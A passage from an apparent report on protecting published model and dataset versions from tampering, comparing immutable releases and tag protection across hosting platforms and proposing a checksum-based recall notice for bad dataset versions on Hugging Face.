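Making releases immutable is optional, and older releases remain changeable unless their developers republish them, according to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025). The protection covers only releases, not every Git tag. Very few model owners on Hugging Face make release tags, so a similar optional feature there might reach few repositories at first. It would not help users who load `main`.

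Some other hosting platforms restrict changes to published versions. Forgejo, software for running a Git hosting site, lets a repository's managers decide who may create or update particular tags, according to Forgejo's *Branch and tag protection*. This limits the damage from a junior member's stolen token, but presumably not from a manager's stolen account. Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, normally treats the files in a published record as final and gives a corrected version its own DOI. Kaggle numbers dataset versions, but it is unclear whether Kaggle or ModelScope stops an owner from altering or deleting a published version.

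### Warning people who have a bad version

Removing a bad dataset from a hub protects only people who haven't downloaded it yet. For software, published security notices partly solve this problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289*, for example, lists the versions of `transformers` affected by the settings-file flaw. A scanner can compare such notices with a project's list of installed libraries and warn the developers, without anyone needing to know who they are.

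Datasets don't seem to have an equivalent system. The owner of a public dataset usually can't contact its users either. In the forum thread *Webhook to track dataset downloads*, DataBoutique asked for an automatic message whenever someone downloaded one of their datasets. Someone replied that webhooks cover changes to the repository and community activity such as comments. Owners who gate a dataset could email everyone who requested access, but gating makes every user fill in a form, which is a lot of inconvenience for a warning that may never be necessary.

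An owner who finds bad rows can currently put a notice on the dataset card and open a discussion, but this reaches only people who visit the page or watch the repository or its owner.

A better recall notice would list the dataset's name, the bad commit hashes and the checksums of the bad files. The `datasets` library, or a separate scanner, could then search each user's machine for them. This should be fairly simple because the cache, as Hugging Face describes it, already labels commits and files by their hashes. Searching by checksum would also find bad files that came from someone else's copy of the dataset, which matters because much of the data on the Hub appears in several repositories.

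The search would miss users who streamed the data, cleared their cache or merged the rows into another dataset. Teams that saved the commit hash with each model could search those records instead. They would still have to decide whether to retrain their models.
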